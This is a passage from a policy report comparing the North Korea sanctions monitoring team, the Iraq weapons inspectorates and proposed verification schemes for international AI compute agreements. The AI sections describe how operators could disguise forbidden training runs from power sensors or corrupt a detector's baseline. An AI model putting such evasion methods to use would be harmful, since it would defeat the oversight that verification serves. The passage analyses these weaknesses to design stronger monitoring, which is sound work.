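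The MSMT attributes nearly all these figures to an unnamed "MSMT participating state", so readers cannot tell whether two claims came from the same government.

The MSMT cites both the unnamed government's figure of up to 9 million rounds of ammunition and a lower estimate from the Open Source Centre, a British non-profit. The centre had estimated from public information that Russian ships delivered 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. Even the top of that range is less than two-thirds of 9 million, although it covers a period about eight months longer. The two figures may not conflict, because 9 million was a maximum and the centre seems to have counted fewer types of ammunition. But the MSMT does not try to reconcile them or explain how the government reached its figure.

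Other findings have better support. Russia and North Korea both acknowledged the troop deployment in April 2025, and Conflict Armament Research had independently identified North Korean missiles in Ukraine. States had told the sanctions committee about oil deliveries of roughly 300,000 barrels, only 60% of the 2024 cap, but the Open Source Centre and the BBC counted 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian terminal between March and October 2024 and estimated that they had delivered more than a million barrels.

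The MSMT also published the identifying numbers of four ships and six cargo aircraft, which insurers and airports can act on. However, the UN panel had already reported on the four ships, and the MSMT refers readers to a US Treasury press release for the people and firms accused of arranging shipments.

### Later reports and the right of reply

A second report, on cyber theft and IT workers, followed in October 2025. The third, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), appeared on 16 September. It estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working abroad in breach of the sanctions, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. An estimated 20,000 to 70,000 of them are in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, which leaves 600 to 1,280 in all other countries combined. The MSMT expresses "high confidence"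 in its findings. That may be justified for the existence of the labour programme, but hardly for the number of workers in China, where the top of the range is 3.5 times the bottom.

In its first report, the MSMT did not mention giving anyone a chance to reply. Before publishing the third, it notified 35 countries, nearly all the ones it was about to name. It then included replies that contained substantive new information or described action the country had taken. It might therefore leave out a government's simple denial, which gives an accused party a weaker right of reply than it should have.

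| | UN panel (2009–2024) | MSMT (from 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Council resolution, renewed yearly | Joint statement, with no end date |
| Membership | Eight experts, including nationals of all five permanent members | Eleven governments, without Russia or China |
| Access to intelligence | Whatever governments chose to share, and less in later years | Whatever members choose to pool |
| Reports | Two a year, across the sanctions | Three by December 2026, one subject each |
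| Right of reply | Offered before publication | Not mentioned in the first report; advance notice for the third |
| Standing with other states | A UN body, though Russia called it biased | Less authority in the eyes of some Council members |

### Gains and losses outside the UN

Penton-Voak, the panel's former coordinator, argued soon after the veto that UN sanctions would be best monitored from outside the UN. The panel could publish only what all its experts accepted, so the Russian and Chinese experts could remove findings. He wrote in 38 North that governments shared less of their best material after seeing it go unused.

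The MSMT avoids both problems, and its choice of subjects suggests it has used that freedom. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) warned that members might go easy on China to protect their trade, or on Russia to protect ceasefire talks over Ukraine. Yet the first report was about Russia, and the third placed nearly all the workers in those two countries, though outsiders cannot know what the members left out.

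It is less clear that the MSMT works faster. Members can share evidence without worrying that a Russian expert will see it, but they took seven months to publish their first report, and almost 11 months passed between the second and third. Penton-Voak had suggested something closer to quarterly reports, with separate reports on incidents as they happened.

The MSMT also lacks the panel's internal critics. The UN panel always had experts from the five permanent members, Japan and South Korea, according to Crisis Group, and the Chinese and Russian experts routinely questioned the others' evidence. In 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to a report. These challenges were often obstructive, but findings that survived them were harder to dismiss. The MSMT's 11 members are all American allies or close partners, and none has an obvious reason to test a claim against Russia as hard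 as a Russian expert would.

North Korea rejects the MSMT. In January 2026 its UN mission called the group's activities "illegal" and said its members had "recklessly formed" it outside the UN system, according to Kim's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*. After the MSMT's third report, North Korea called it a "ghost group", according to Hou's (2026) *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*. It is hard to see what law the MSMT breaks, since the sanctions still bind every state and governments do not need the Council's permission to publish what they know.

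Doubts among other states are more damaging. Security Council Report found that some Council members do not think the MSMT carries the same authority as a body the Council created. A former panel member had predicted in 38 North's *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* (2024) that a non-UN body would have considerably less influence. The legal difference is small, because states could ignore the UN panel's letters too. But a neutral government can answer a UN letter without appearing to take sides, and may not feel able to answer one from the United States and its allies. Multinational companies will probably be more receptive, since they fear losing access to Western banks.

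The reports may have contributed to some sanctions. In late October 2026 the 11 states and the European Union cited the MSMT's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But governments that supply the evidence could have imposed sanctions without a joint report, so it is hard to tell how much the MSMT added.

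The MSMT's members treat it as second best. When they sent their first report to the Council, they wrote that the MSMT "does not replace the Panel" (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 29 May 2025*, 2025). In September 2026 they asked the Council to restore the panel with its old strength and structure (Mr. Sanctions, *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers*, 2026). Until that happens, wider membership would help. The MSMT has no member from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, and the Lowy Institute points out that sanctioned states often use developing countries for illicit business.

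### The proposal for Iran

On 1 October 2026, two weeks after Russia and China vetoed the Iran panel's renewal, the United States called for a multilateral body to monitor the Iran sanctions, Massoud reported. No such body appears to have started work by early December.

A similar team for Iran would have a harder task than the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Russia and China dislike the North Korea sanctions but accept that they exist, whereas they regard the Iran sanctions as void. A government that did not want to answer questions about a shipment to Iran could adopt the same view. The likely founders would also be poor judges of the evidence, because the United States has been at war with Iran, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback.

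### A coalition of chip-making states

The states that design and make advanced AI chips could monitor exports in the same way, without a Security Council vote or China's consent. They would know far more about chips than the MSMT knows about North Korea, because the main sellers are subject to their laws. The United States is home to Nvidia, Taiwan to TSMC, and South Korea to leading memory makers. These governments could set up a shared chip registry and require companies to use it. Taiwan, which cannot join a UN body, could be a full member of the group.

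Pooling these records would help with cases like the alleged Super Micro scheme, in which servers reached China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. An American official might see only a lawful export, and a Taiwanese official might see only goods in transit. With a shared registry, either official could see that the servers had never reached the address on the sales record.

But a chip coalition would have even less authority than the MSMT, which relies on resolutions that Russia and China voted for. Without a treaty, it would enforce its members' own export controls. A Chinese company that bought smuggled chips would have helped to break American law, but not any rule that China had accepted. If the coalition asked Malaysia to search a data centre, Malaysia would have no international duty to agree.

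The members would also have to agree on what they were enforcing. After the United States decided to allow H200 sales to China, a report tracing H200s to China might have described lawful trade. Members that compete to sell chips could disagree about such changes, and each might be more eager to investigate a rival's distributors than its own.

The coalition's hardest problem would be monitoring its own members. Export records do not cover chips that stay in a member's own country, and many of the largest AI data centres are in the United States. In 2021 the UN's Libya panel found the United States in breach of an arms embargo. A team that reported through a committee of governments that included the United States would find it much harder to reach such a finding. Japanese or Dutch inspectors could check American sites, but their governments depend on the United States for advanced chips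 and defence, and China would be unlikely to trust the result.

Some of the MSMT's weaknesses would be easy to avoid. A chip coalition could label its sources "State A" and "State B", which would hide their identities but show readers which claims came from separate governments. It could print every reply, including flat denials, and publish its rules for choosing cases and approving findings. It would also need good lawyers. Penton-Voak warned that a monitoring body outside the UN could be swamped by lawsuits from those it named, and a large chip distributor could afford a long court case.

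Countries that buy chips should be members too. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates might accept inspections in return for faster licences, and their technical staff could challenge findings that suited the sellers. China would be harder to win over, but the coalition could offer it verified counts of the chips in American data centres in exchange for counts of those in Chinese ones. Without such an offer, China would have little reason to treat the coalition's reports as different from American intelligence.

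## Panels without site access compared with standing inspectorates

Giving China verified counts of American chips would require people inside the data centres, and no sanctions panel has a right of entry. A standing inspectorate is a permanent organisation with its own technical staff and agreed rights to visit sites. The IAEA is the inspectorate for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the one for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Security Council also created two temporary inspectorates for Iraq, UNSCOM in 1991 and its successor UNMOVIC in 1999. These two are the best test of what site access adds, because the government they were inspecting was trying to deceive them.

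### Staff, money and rights

After the Gulf War, resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had to find these and oversee their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. In May 1991 Iraq agreed in writing to very broad inspection rights, which UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) sets out. Inspectors could enter any site without notice, copy records, interview staff, photograph from the air, and take samples of any kind abroad for analysis.

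| | Sanctions panel | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Usually four to eight consultants | Over 60 at headquarters and up to 100 in Baghdad (1998) | 75 professionals at headquarters and over 200 people in Iraq (early 2003) |
| Money | UN budget | Frozen Iraqi assets and donations, then 0.8% of Iraq's oil revenue | A share of Iraq's oil revenue |
| Entry | By invitation | Any site, without notice | Any site, without notice |
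| Samples | No laboratory of its own | National laboratories, sometimes only one per sample | At least two laboratories from a network of 11, with a portion for Iraq |
| Baseline | States' reports, often missing | Iraq's declarations of weapons and dual-use equipment | The same, with a new declaration in December 2002 |
| Continuity | One-year contracts | Mostly staff on loan, many for one or two missions | UN contracts and a roster of trained inspectors |

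UNSCOM had spent close to $120 million by October 1996, or about $22 million a year. The true cost was higher, because governments also lent it experts, aircraft and laboratories free of charge. The OPCW, a permanent body, had a budget of about €71 million for 2020, according to *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It plans 210 inspections of chemical plants in 2026 and 241 in 2027, according to India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement to the treaty's members.

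A baseline inventory matters as much as the right of entry. In January 1994 Iraq gave UNSCOM new lists of its dual-use equipment. Inspectors visited the sites to check the lists, then installed cameras and sensors. If a machine later disappeared, they could ask Iraq where it had gone.

### What UNSCOM found

Iraq was supposed to declare all its banned weapons, UNSCOM would check the declaration, and the two would destroy the weapons together. Instead, Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons alone and hid others. In March 1992 it admitted failing to declare more than 24,000 chemical munitions and 92 missiles.

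Iraq's account of the nerve agent VX changed in the same way. Iraq said in 1991 that it had only done laboratory research. After UNSCOM found evidence of much more, Iraq declared in 1996 that it had made 3.9 tonnes, as UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) recounts. Iraq still denied putting VX into weapons. Inspectors then dug up pieces of missile warheads that Iraq had destroyed in 1991, which a panel limited to written requests could not have done, and laboratories found breakdown products of nerve agents on some of them.

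UNSCOM reported its suspicions of a biological weapons programme in December 1994. After Iraq's weapons chief defected in August 1995, Iraq handed over a large cache of documents from his chicken farm. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) acknowledges that these documents showed Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, and that it had to revise earlier findings that had favoured Iraq. UNSCOM had based those findings largely on Iraq's declarations, which it took at face value despite having some of the strongest inspection rights any state has ever granted.

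By March 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, according to UNSCOM (1998). Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, later pointed out that Iraq had itself declared nearly all the weapons destroyed in this period. The inspectors contributed mainly by catching Iraq in contradictions, which led it to admit more. They seldom came across a hidden stockpile.

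Inspectors in Iraq improved on the border checks of the Oil-for-Food Programme. From 1996, both Iraq and the supplier had to report sales of dual-use equipment. Inspectors checked the equipment on arrival and returned later to see whether it was still where Iraq had said it would be. An inspectorate for AI chips could do the same.

### How UNSCOM lost its independence

In 1998 governments were paying more than 40 of the 60-odd people at UNSCOM's headquarters. The United States supplied a U-2 spy plane, and governments provided nearly all the satellite images and the analysts who interpreted them. Iraq complained that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence for hostile states. It expelled the American inspectors in November 1997 and stopped all inspections on 31 October 1998. UNSCOM's staff left that December, just before American and British air strikes.

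Iraq's complaint was partly an excuse, since it had much to hide. But in January 1999 the United States admitted that UN inspectors had installed surveillance equipment used to spy on Saddam Hussein, according to ABC 17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq.

The Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which hired nearly all its staff directly, bought most of its own equipment and purchased commercial satellite images. Apart from Hans Blix, its executive chairman, only one office could receive intelligence from governments, and UNMOVIC could not give them any in return. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* acknowledges that this may have discouraged some governments from sharing what they knew. The policy was probably worth that loss, since an inspectorate that the host country believes to be spying may soon have no access at all.

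### Why UNMOVIC's findings did not prevent war

UNMOVIC inspectors reached Iraq on 27 November 2002. By 18 March 2003 they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspector had visited before. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the same totals and also counts 237 IAEA inspections at 148 sites. According to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the Council in February that UNMOVIC had carried out all its inspections without notice and that Iraq had almost always let the teams in promptly.

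The inspectors found some violations. UNMOVIC oversaw the destruction of about 70 of Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles, which could fly further than the Council allowed, and found a small number of empty chemical warheads. It found no sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical or biological weapons, and none of the mobile laboratories that intelligence agencies had described.

Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 made this result hard to interpret. In a 1997 letter to the Council, quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq said it had carried out the destruction "entirely unrecorded". It claimed, for example, to have destroyed 157 bombs built for biological agents. By 2003, UNSCOM and UNMOVIC had dug up the remains of 128. The other 29 might have been in pieces too small to count, or still intact in storage. In June 2003, Blix warned the Council against assuming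 that something exists "just because it is unaccounted for", according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003).

Inspections that find nothing also do little to change the mind of someone already convinced. Suppose a secret stockpile, if there was one, was equally likely to be at any of 1,000 sites, and inspectors searched 411 of them thoroughly and found nothing. A government that was 50% sure the stockpile existed should now be about 37% sure, and one that was 90% sure should still be about 84% sure.

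More time would have helped UNMOVIC. It had asked for private interviews with 54 Iraqi scientists and had held only 14. It had just received the names of people who said they had helped to destroy Iraq's anthrax when the Secretary-General withdrew all UN staff on 18 March, the day before the war began.

UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate in Iraq, could not decide how much time it had or how much doubt was acceptable. Its evidence did not persuade most of the Council that force was necessary (Congressional Research Service, 2003), but the United States and Britain invaded Iraq anyway. American-led teams later searched the country and found old chemical munitions but no active weapons programme. The inspectors had been right about what they could observe, but the two governments had not been willing to rely on them.

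### Inspectors need consent too

Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions when it accepted UNSCOM, and it still obstructed inspections. In 1991 Iraqis fired shots to stop one nuclear inspection team from taking photographs and held another in a car park for four days.

Other governments have ended inspections more completely. Nuclear inspectors have been out of North Korea since 2009, and the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists staying ready to return "if and when requested" among the agency's aims. In Iran, the attacks of June 2025 stopped inspections completely, according to the IAEA (2025). Britain told the Security Council in September 2026 that Iran had not given inspectors access to nuclear sites since the attacks, The National reported. That seems too sweeping if it means every site, because the IAEA said in November 2025 that its inspectors had returned to many of the facilities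 the attacks missed. But Iran had also gone more than five months without sending required reports on its uranium stockpiles, according to a *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board. Inspectors who cannot see the stockpile and have no declaration to check are little better placed than a panel without site access.

Great powers have admitted inspectors when the arrangement was mutual. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes how, under the first START treaty, American and Russian inspectors were stationed around the clock at some of each other's facilities and checked every vehicle big enough to carry a banned item. Inspectors could do something similar at the gates of a chip factory. However, Russia halted inspections under the successor treaty in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine. An AI inspectorate could likewise lose access over a dispute unrelated to AI.

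When a government expels inspectors, the expulsion warns other states. A panel that has never had site access can't provide this warning, because it has no access to lose. The warning is useful only if other states have agreed how to respond.

### What each kind of body can prove

A panel may be able to trace a vacuum pump to a front company in Tehran and show that the sale broke the rules, but it cannot tell whether the pump is now in a centrifuge plant or a drug factory. An inspector can check by visiting the declared address.

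An inspector who finds a declared pump in a drug factory has confirmed one line of Iran's declaration, but Iran might have ten more pumps at a site it has never mentioned. Insiders and exiles have often exposed such sites. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA then inspected and found violations. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was not subject to inspection because the Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspectors. A panel is well suited to collecting and testing such leads, but it usually needs an inspectorate to determine what they mean.

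AI would be harder to inspect than chemical weapons in one respect, because a training run leaves no residue in the building. Laboratories found chemical traces on warheads that Iraq had blown up in 1991, even though they tested them years later. Once an AI operator had deleted the records and moved the finished model, an inspector would find the same chips that were there before the training run.

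### Inside a data centre

Counting chips would be the simplest task for an inspector with a right of entry. It would reveal how much computing power a company has and how it arranges its machines, and most companies could probably tolerate disclosing that.

Inspectors could learn more from a large data centre's logs, which record which chips worked on which job, for how long and for which customer. They could see, for example, that 10,000 chips had spent twelve days on a single job. The operator writes the logs, though, so inspectors would have to check them against outside records such as electricity meter readings. The logs would also expose customers' names and the company's research schedule.

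To learn what a computing job was, inspectors would have to sample the computation. They could choose a short stretch of a training run at random, repeat it from saved records and see whether the results matched. They would need the model and its training data, the operator's most valuable secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules about data-centre computations today, but that about five years of serious effort could make it possible. One of their schemes would install special checking hardware in data centres and run the sensitive comparisons in a separate data centre that both sides had inspected.

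Operators would have good reason to worry about theft, because a model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Inspectors might also see customers' data or military work, or learn enough about the building to help a saboteur. The United States rejected a verification scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information, and the UNSCOM affair would give Chinese officials reason to distrust American inspectors.

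Some of UNMOVIC's precautions would carry over to an AI inspectorate. The inspectorate should employ its own staff and own its equipment. When it takes a sample of records, it should leave an identical sealed copy with the operator and have two separate teams analyse the data inside the building, so that neither side has to trust a single result. Inspectors could bring two identical measuring devices, let the operator choose one to take apart, then use the other and leave it behind. Companies could make inspections easier by keeping military work in separate buildings.

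The cost of inspections should not be an obstacle. Four visits a year to each of 200 declared data centres would total 800 visits, slightly more than UNMOVIC made in 16 weeks. The visits would take longer than a search of an Iraqi warehouse and need scarcer specialists. But the OPCW's entire budget for 2020 was less than a quarter of the $375 million that a single cluster of 10,000 chips might cost.

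### Combining inspectors with a panel

An AI agreement could split monitoring between two teams. Each member would declare its large data centres and its chips, and inspectors would check those declarations. A panel of perhaps eight investigators would look for anything undeclared, using customs seizures, company registers, satellite images and tips from employees.

Suppose inspectors found that 2,000 of the 10,000 chips at a Malaysian site were missing and gave the panel the serial numbers. The panel might trace a payment to a haulage firm, then find new cooling units on a warehouse in another member state. It would send the address to the inspectors, who would go and count any chips there. If the warehouse was in a country outside the agreement, the panel could publish its evidence, but neither the panel nor the inspectors would have a right to enter.

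The panel and the inspectors should share very little beyond serial numbers and addresses, because the panel would have to deal with intelligence agencies, and operators would not want those agencies to learn what inspectors had seen. Separate teams are harder to staff, however. UNMOVIC's field teams and its analysts competed for the same few experienced people.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for visits to suspect sites. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, which may not refuse, and the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote, so an accused state and a few allies could not block it. But states apparently never used this power in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the state that demanded it. Letting the panel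 request inspections as well would reduce that risk for governments.

In twelve hours, an operator could easily erase the logs but could not empty a warehouse of 1,250 servers unnoticed. At an undeclared site, inspectors would therefore probably learn how many chips there were but not what the chips had computed. The agreement could deal with this by making it a breach to run any large undeclared site, whatever its purpose. It could also make it a breach to refuse inspectors entry, which the panel could report from outside.

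## Monitoring chips compared with monitoring training

A payment to a haulage firm can lead investigators to missing chips, but it doesn't show what the chips have been used for. Sanctions panels deal mostly with goods that cross borders, and each crossing leaves records with several parties. The seller keeps an invoice, the carrier a cargo list and customs a declaration, so a smuggler has to make all these records match. The North Korea panel exposed the false papers for the Wise Honest's coal by contacting the firm named as the seller.

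Training a model requires no second party and produces a file. It happens inside a building whose operator keeps the only detailed records. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state cannot reliably learn the details of another state's computations without that state's cooperation.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure nobody uses known chips for forbidden work. Panels of experts have long experience of tracking and finding goods, but very little of checking how a lawful owner uses them.

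### How long a forbidden run takes

In 2023 a US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). The government revoked the order in January 2025, but an international agreement could ban training runs above the same threshold.

A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second at 40% utilisation. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 100,000 chips would need 29 days, and one with 10,000 would need 290. A panel that reported twice a year would probably publish at least once during the slower run, but the faster one could easily start and finish between reports.

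The size limit for training runs matters a great deal. Koopmanschap and Barten collected four proposals for banning large runs, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

| Limit (operations) | Where the figure appears | Time needed with 10,000 chips | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | The strictest proposed ban | 2.9 days | 79 |
| 10²⁵ | Another proposed ban; the EU's trigger for extra duties | 29 days | 790 |
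| 10²⁶ | The former US reporting rule | 290 days | 7,900 |
| 10²⁷ | Two proposed bans | 7.9 years | 79,000 |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 H100s and their cooling equipment fit in a 12-metre container that looks unremarkable from outside. Monitors would therefore have to find individual containers to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only very large data centres to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

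### Why neither limit holds still

If an agreement capped a developer at 10,000 chips, the developer could replace them with 10,000 newer chips that were four times as fast, cutting the 290 days to 72 without breaking the cap. The parties could prevent this by capping total computing speed instead of the number of chips, but they would have to agree on how to measure it.

Chips work faster with less precise numbers. Kimpson and colleagues give the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 as 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit ones. If the faster chips in the example also doubled their speed with 8-bit numbers, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in 36 days. Monitors who wrongly assumed 16-bit arithmetic would count only half the operations.

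Better algorithms are a more serious problem for a limit on operations, because they let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years at the lowest rate, and less than 3 × 10²² at the highest.

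Those yearly rates may overstate how quickly a developer confined to a small hidden cluster would improve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated gains from 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both gave larger gains in larger training runs. However, this evidence ends in 2023, so it is a weak guide to the next few years.

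Barnett would restrict research that makes training more efficient, and suggests interviewing researchers regularly to check compliance. Such a restriction would be very hard to police, since researchers can email a new method abroad.

Developers can also improve a model after training it within the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several ways to do this, such as training it on a larger model's answers or letting it compute for longer on each question. An agreement that counted only the original training run would miss these improvements.

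### Ways to check training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that monitors must establish both that declared work complied with the rules and that no undeclared work took place. Most methods help with only part of this.

Monitoring is easiest to start with declared chip inventories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. This could begin immediately if operators let the inspectors in. Inspectors would learn how much computing power a site had, and therefore the most computation it could have done, but not what the chips were used for.

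An inventory also leaves out undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. 1% of those, or 10,000 chips, would be enough for the 290-day run.

Monitors could use workload records to check whether enough chip time was left over for a forbidden training run. Suppose 20,000 chips ran for 100 days and monitors confirmed 95% of the logged work. The unconfirmed 100,000 chip-days could hold about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation, far below a limit of 10²⁶. But 29 such sites working together could reach that limit, so monitors would have to add up the unexplained time across sites.

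Ordinary logs already exist, but monitors need a way to catch false ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device to be placed on every data line into and out of a data centre. The device would give monitors a cryptographic hash of the traffic without showing them the contents. Monitors could later choose hashes at random and ask the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

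Cankaya and colleagues think a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network, but it would not prevent the training itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the model out on a drive.

Partial re-running, in which monitors repeat short stretches of training from saved records, can show whether a run happened as the developer described. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 1,000 chips for about 29 days. Monitors would need the code, the data and the model, along with a data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Ansari judges that the method still needs research, and Baker and colleagues say someone has to develop tests to detect code and data designed to fool the check. Even a perfect match would prove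 only that the declared run took place, and the chips might have done something else the rest of the time.

Limits on the connections between chips would make some training impractical without revealing what the chips were doing. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, while chips running a model to answer text questions send out very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. One group would take about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only 226 days to perform 10²⁴.

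Inspectors would need to monitor the cabling, but not the code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough. Ansari considers external limits on cluster size achievable fairly soon, but calls limits built into the chips speculative.

Developers are also learning to train models over slow connections. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained by participants in different places over ordinary internet connections. The model is about a tenth the size of the largest open models, so it does not show that slow connections are adequate for the largest training runs. But an agreement that relied on connection limits would need to retest those limits against each new training method.

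### Devices on and near the chips

A meter inside each chip could count operations directly, which is close to what a compute threshold requires, but it would not show whether the operations belonged to one training run or many permitted jobs. The H100 already has performance counters, but its makers designed them to find faults, and Ansari thinks they would be weak against an operator who wanted to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure hardware, and another four years for enough of it to reach data centres. Some experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board expected verification built into hardware to be in production at scale within two years, while others thought this impossible.

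Sensors outside the chip would not require a new chip design. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The detector learned only from permitted work (answering queries or sitting idle) and flagged anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

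This result is impressive, but the test used one chip and a very small model. At the same false-alarm rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Monitors would have to watch a sample of the chips or combine the sensors' signals.

The operator could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work that the detector learned from. Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, and the detector then missed one kind of hidden training. It raised no alarm on permitted work, so the monitors would have had no warning. To prevent this, they would need to control the chips while making the recordings.

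A single meter on a building's power supply would be less intrusive. Training typically alternates between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, which makes power use rise and fall. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), monitoring for this pattern detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute samples, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model.

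No one has yet shown that the method works on a real data centre's meter. It detects a repeating cycle, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

Power meters are worse at measuring how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100 operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41% of the machine's full capacity, even from a perfect meter. When monitors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions applied, the most an operator could hide fell to 5.9%. For 10,000 chips like those in the earlier example, 41% of a year's capacity would be about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to break a limit of 10²⁶. At 5.9%, it would be about 1.9 × 10²⁵, too little to break that limit but enough to break one of 10²⁵.

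### People who know

A whistleblower can reveal the purpose of a training run, which cannot be learned from a power meter. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use. Monitors would not need access to the building, but they would need a safe way to reach employees.

How well monitors can rely on employees to report a forbidden run depends on how many employees know about it and how loyal they are. If 200 employees knew and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, monitors would have an 87% chance of hearing about it. With 20 employees, the chance would fall to 18%. Real employees influence one another, and a government could choose them for their loyalty, so a lack of reports would be poor evidence of compliance.

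### What a panel could detect

The next table compares six possible obligations with the methods of a sanctions panel that has no right to enter data centres.

| Obligation | Panel methods that could detect a breach | Panel methods that could not | What else monitors would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not export chips to certain buyers | Invoices, customs seizures, serial numbers, company registers | Satellite images of data centres | A legal duty on sellers to disclose |
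| Do not hold more than a set number of chips | Sales totals, ownership records, serial numbers | Import papers for chips made at home | Factory counts and inspections |
| Do not build data centres above a set size | Satellite images, permits, electricity records | Sales papers that omit the final site | Inspections to confirm the number and type of chips |
| Do not train above a set number of operations | Employees' tips; cloud bills as a clue | Invoices, satellite images, company registers | Workload records, re-running and sensors |
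| Test models before release | Employees' tips; a release with no published test results | Shipping papers, satellite images, bank records | Proof that the tested model is the released one |
| Do not steal models | Hacking traces, payments, copies offered for sale | Serial numbers, customs records, satellite images | Access to network logs and the suspected copy |

A panel could spot a company that released a model without publishing any test results, but it would have much more trouble catching one that tested a safer version and released another. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the tests and the released model in protected areas of a chip, which could confirm that the tested and released models were the same without exposing the model. They doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They also note that the tests are still immature, so a genuine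 test of the right model might still miss a dangerous ability.

Model theft resembles the cryptocurrency thefts that the North Korea panel followed, since investigators could study how the hackers got in and whom they paid. But stolen cryptocurrency leaves the owner's account and the transfer appears on a public ledger, whereas someone who steals a model takes a copy and the owner still has the original. Barnett argues that even an honest state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy of a model.

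### Would controlling chips be enough?

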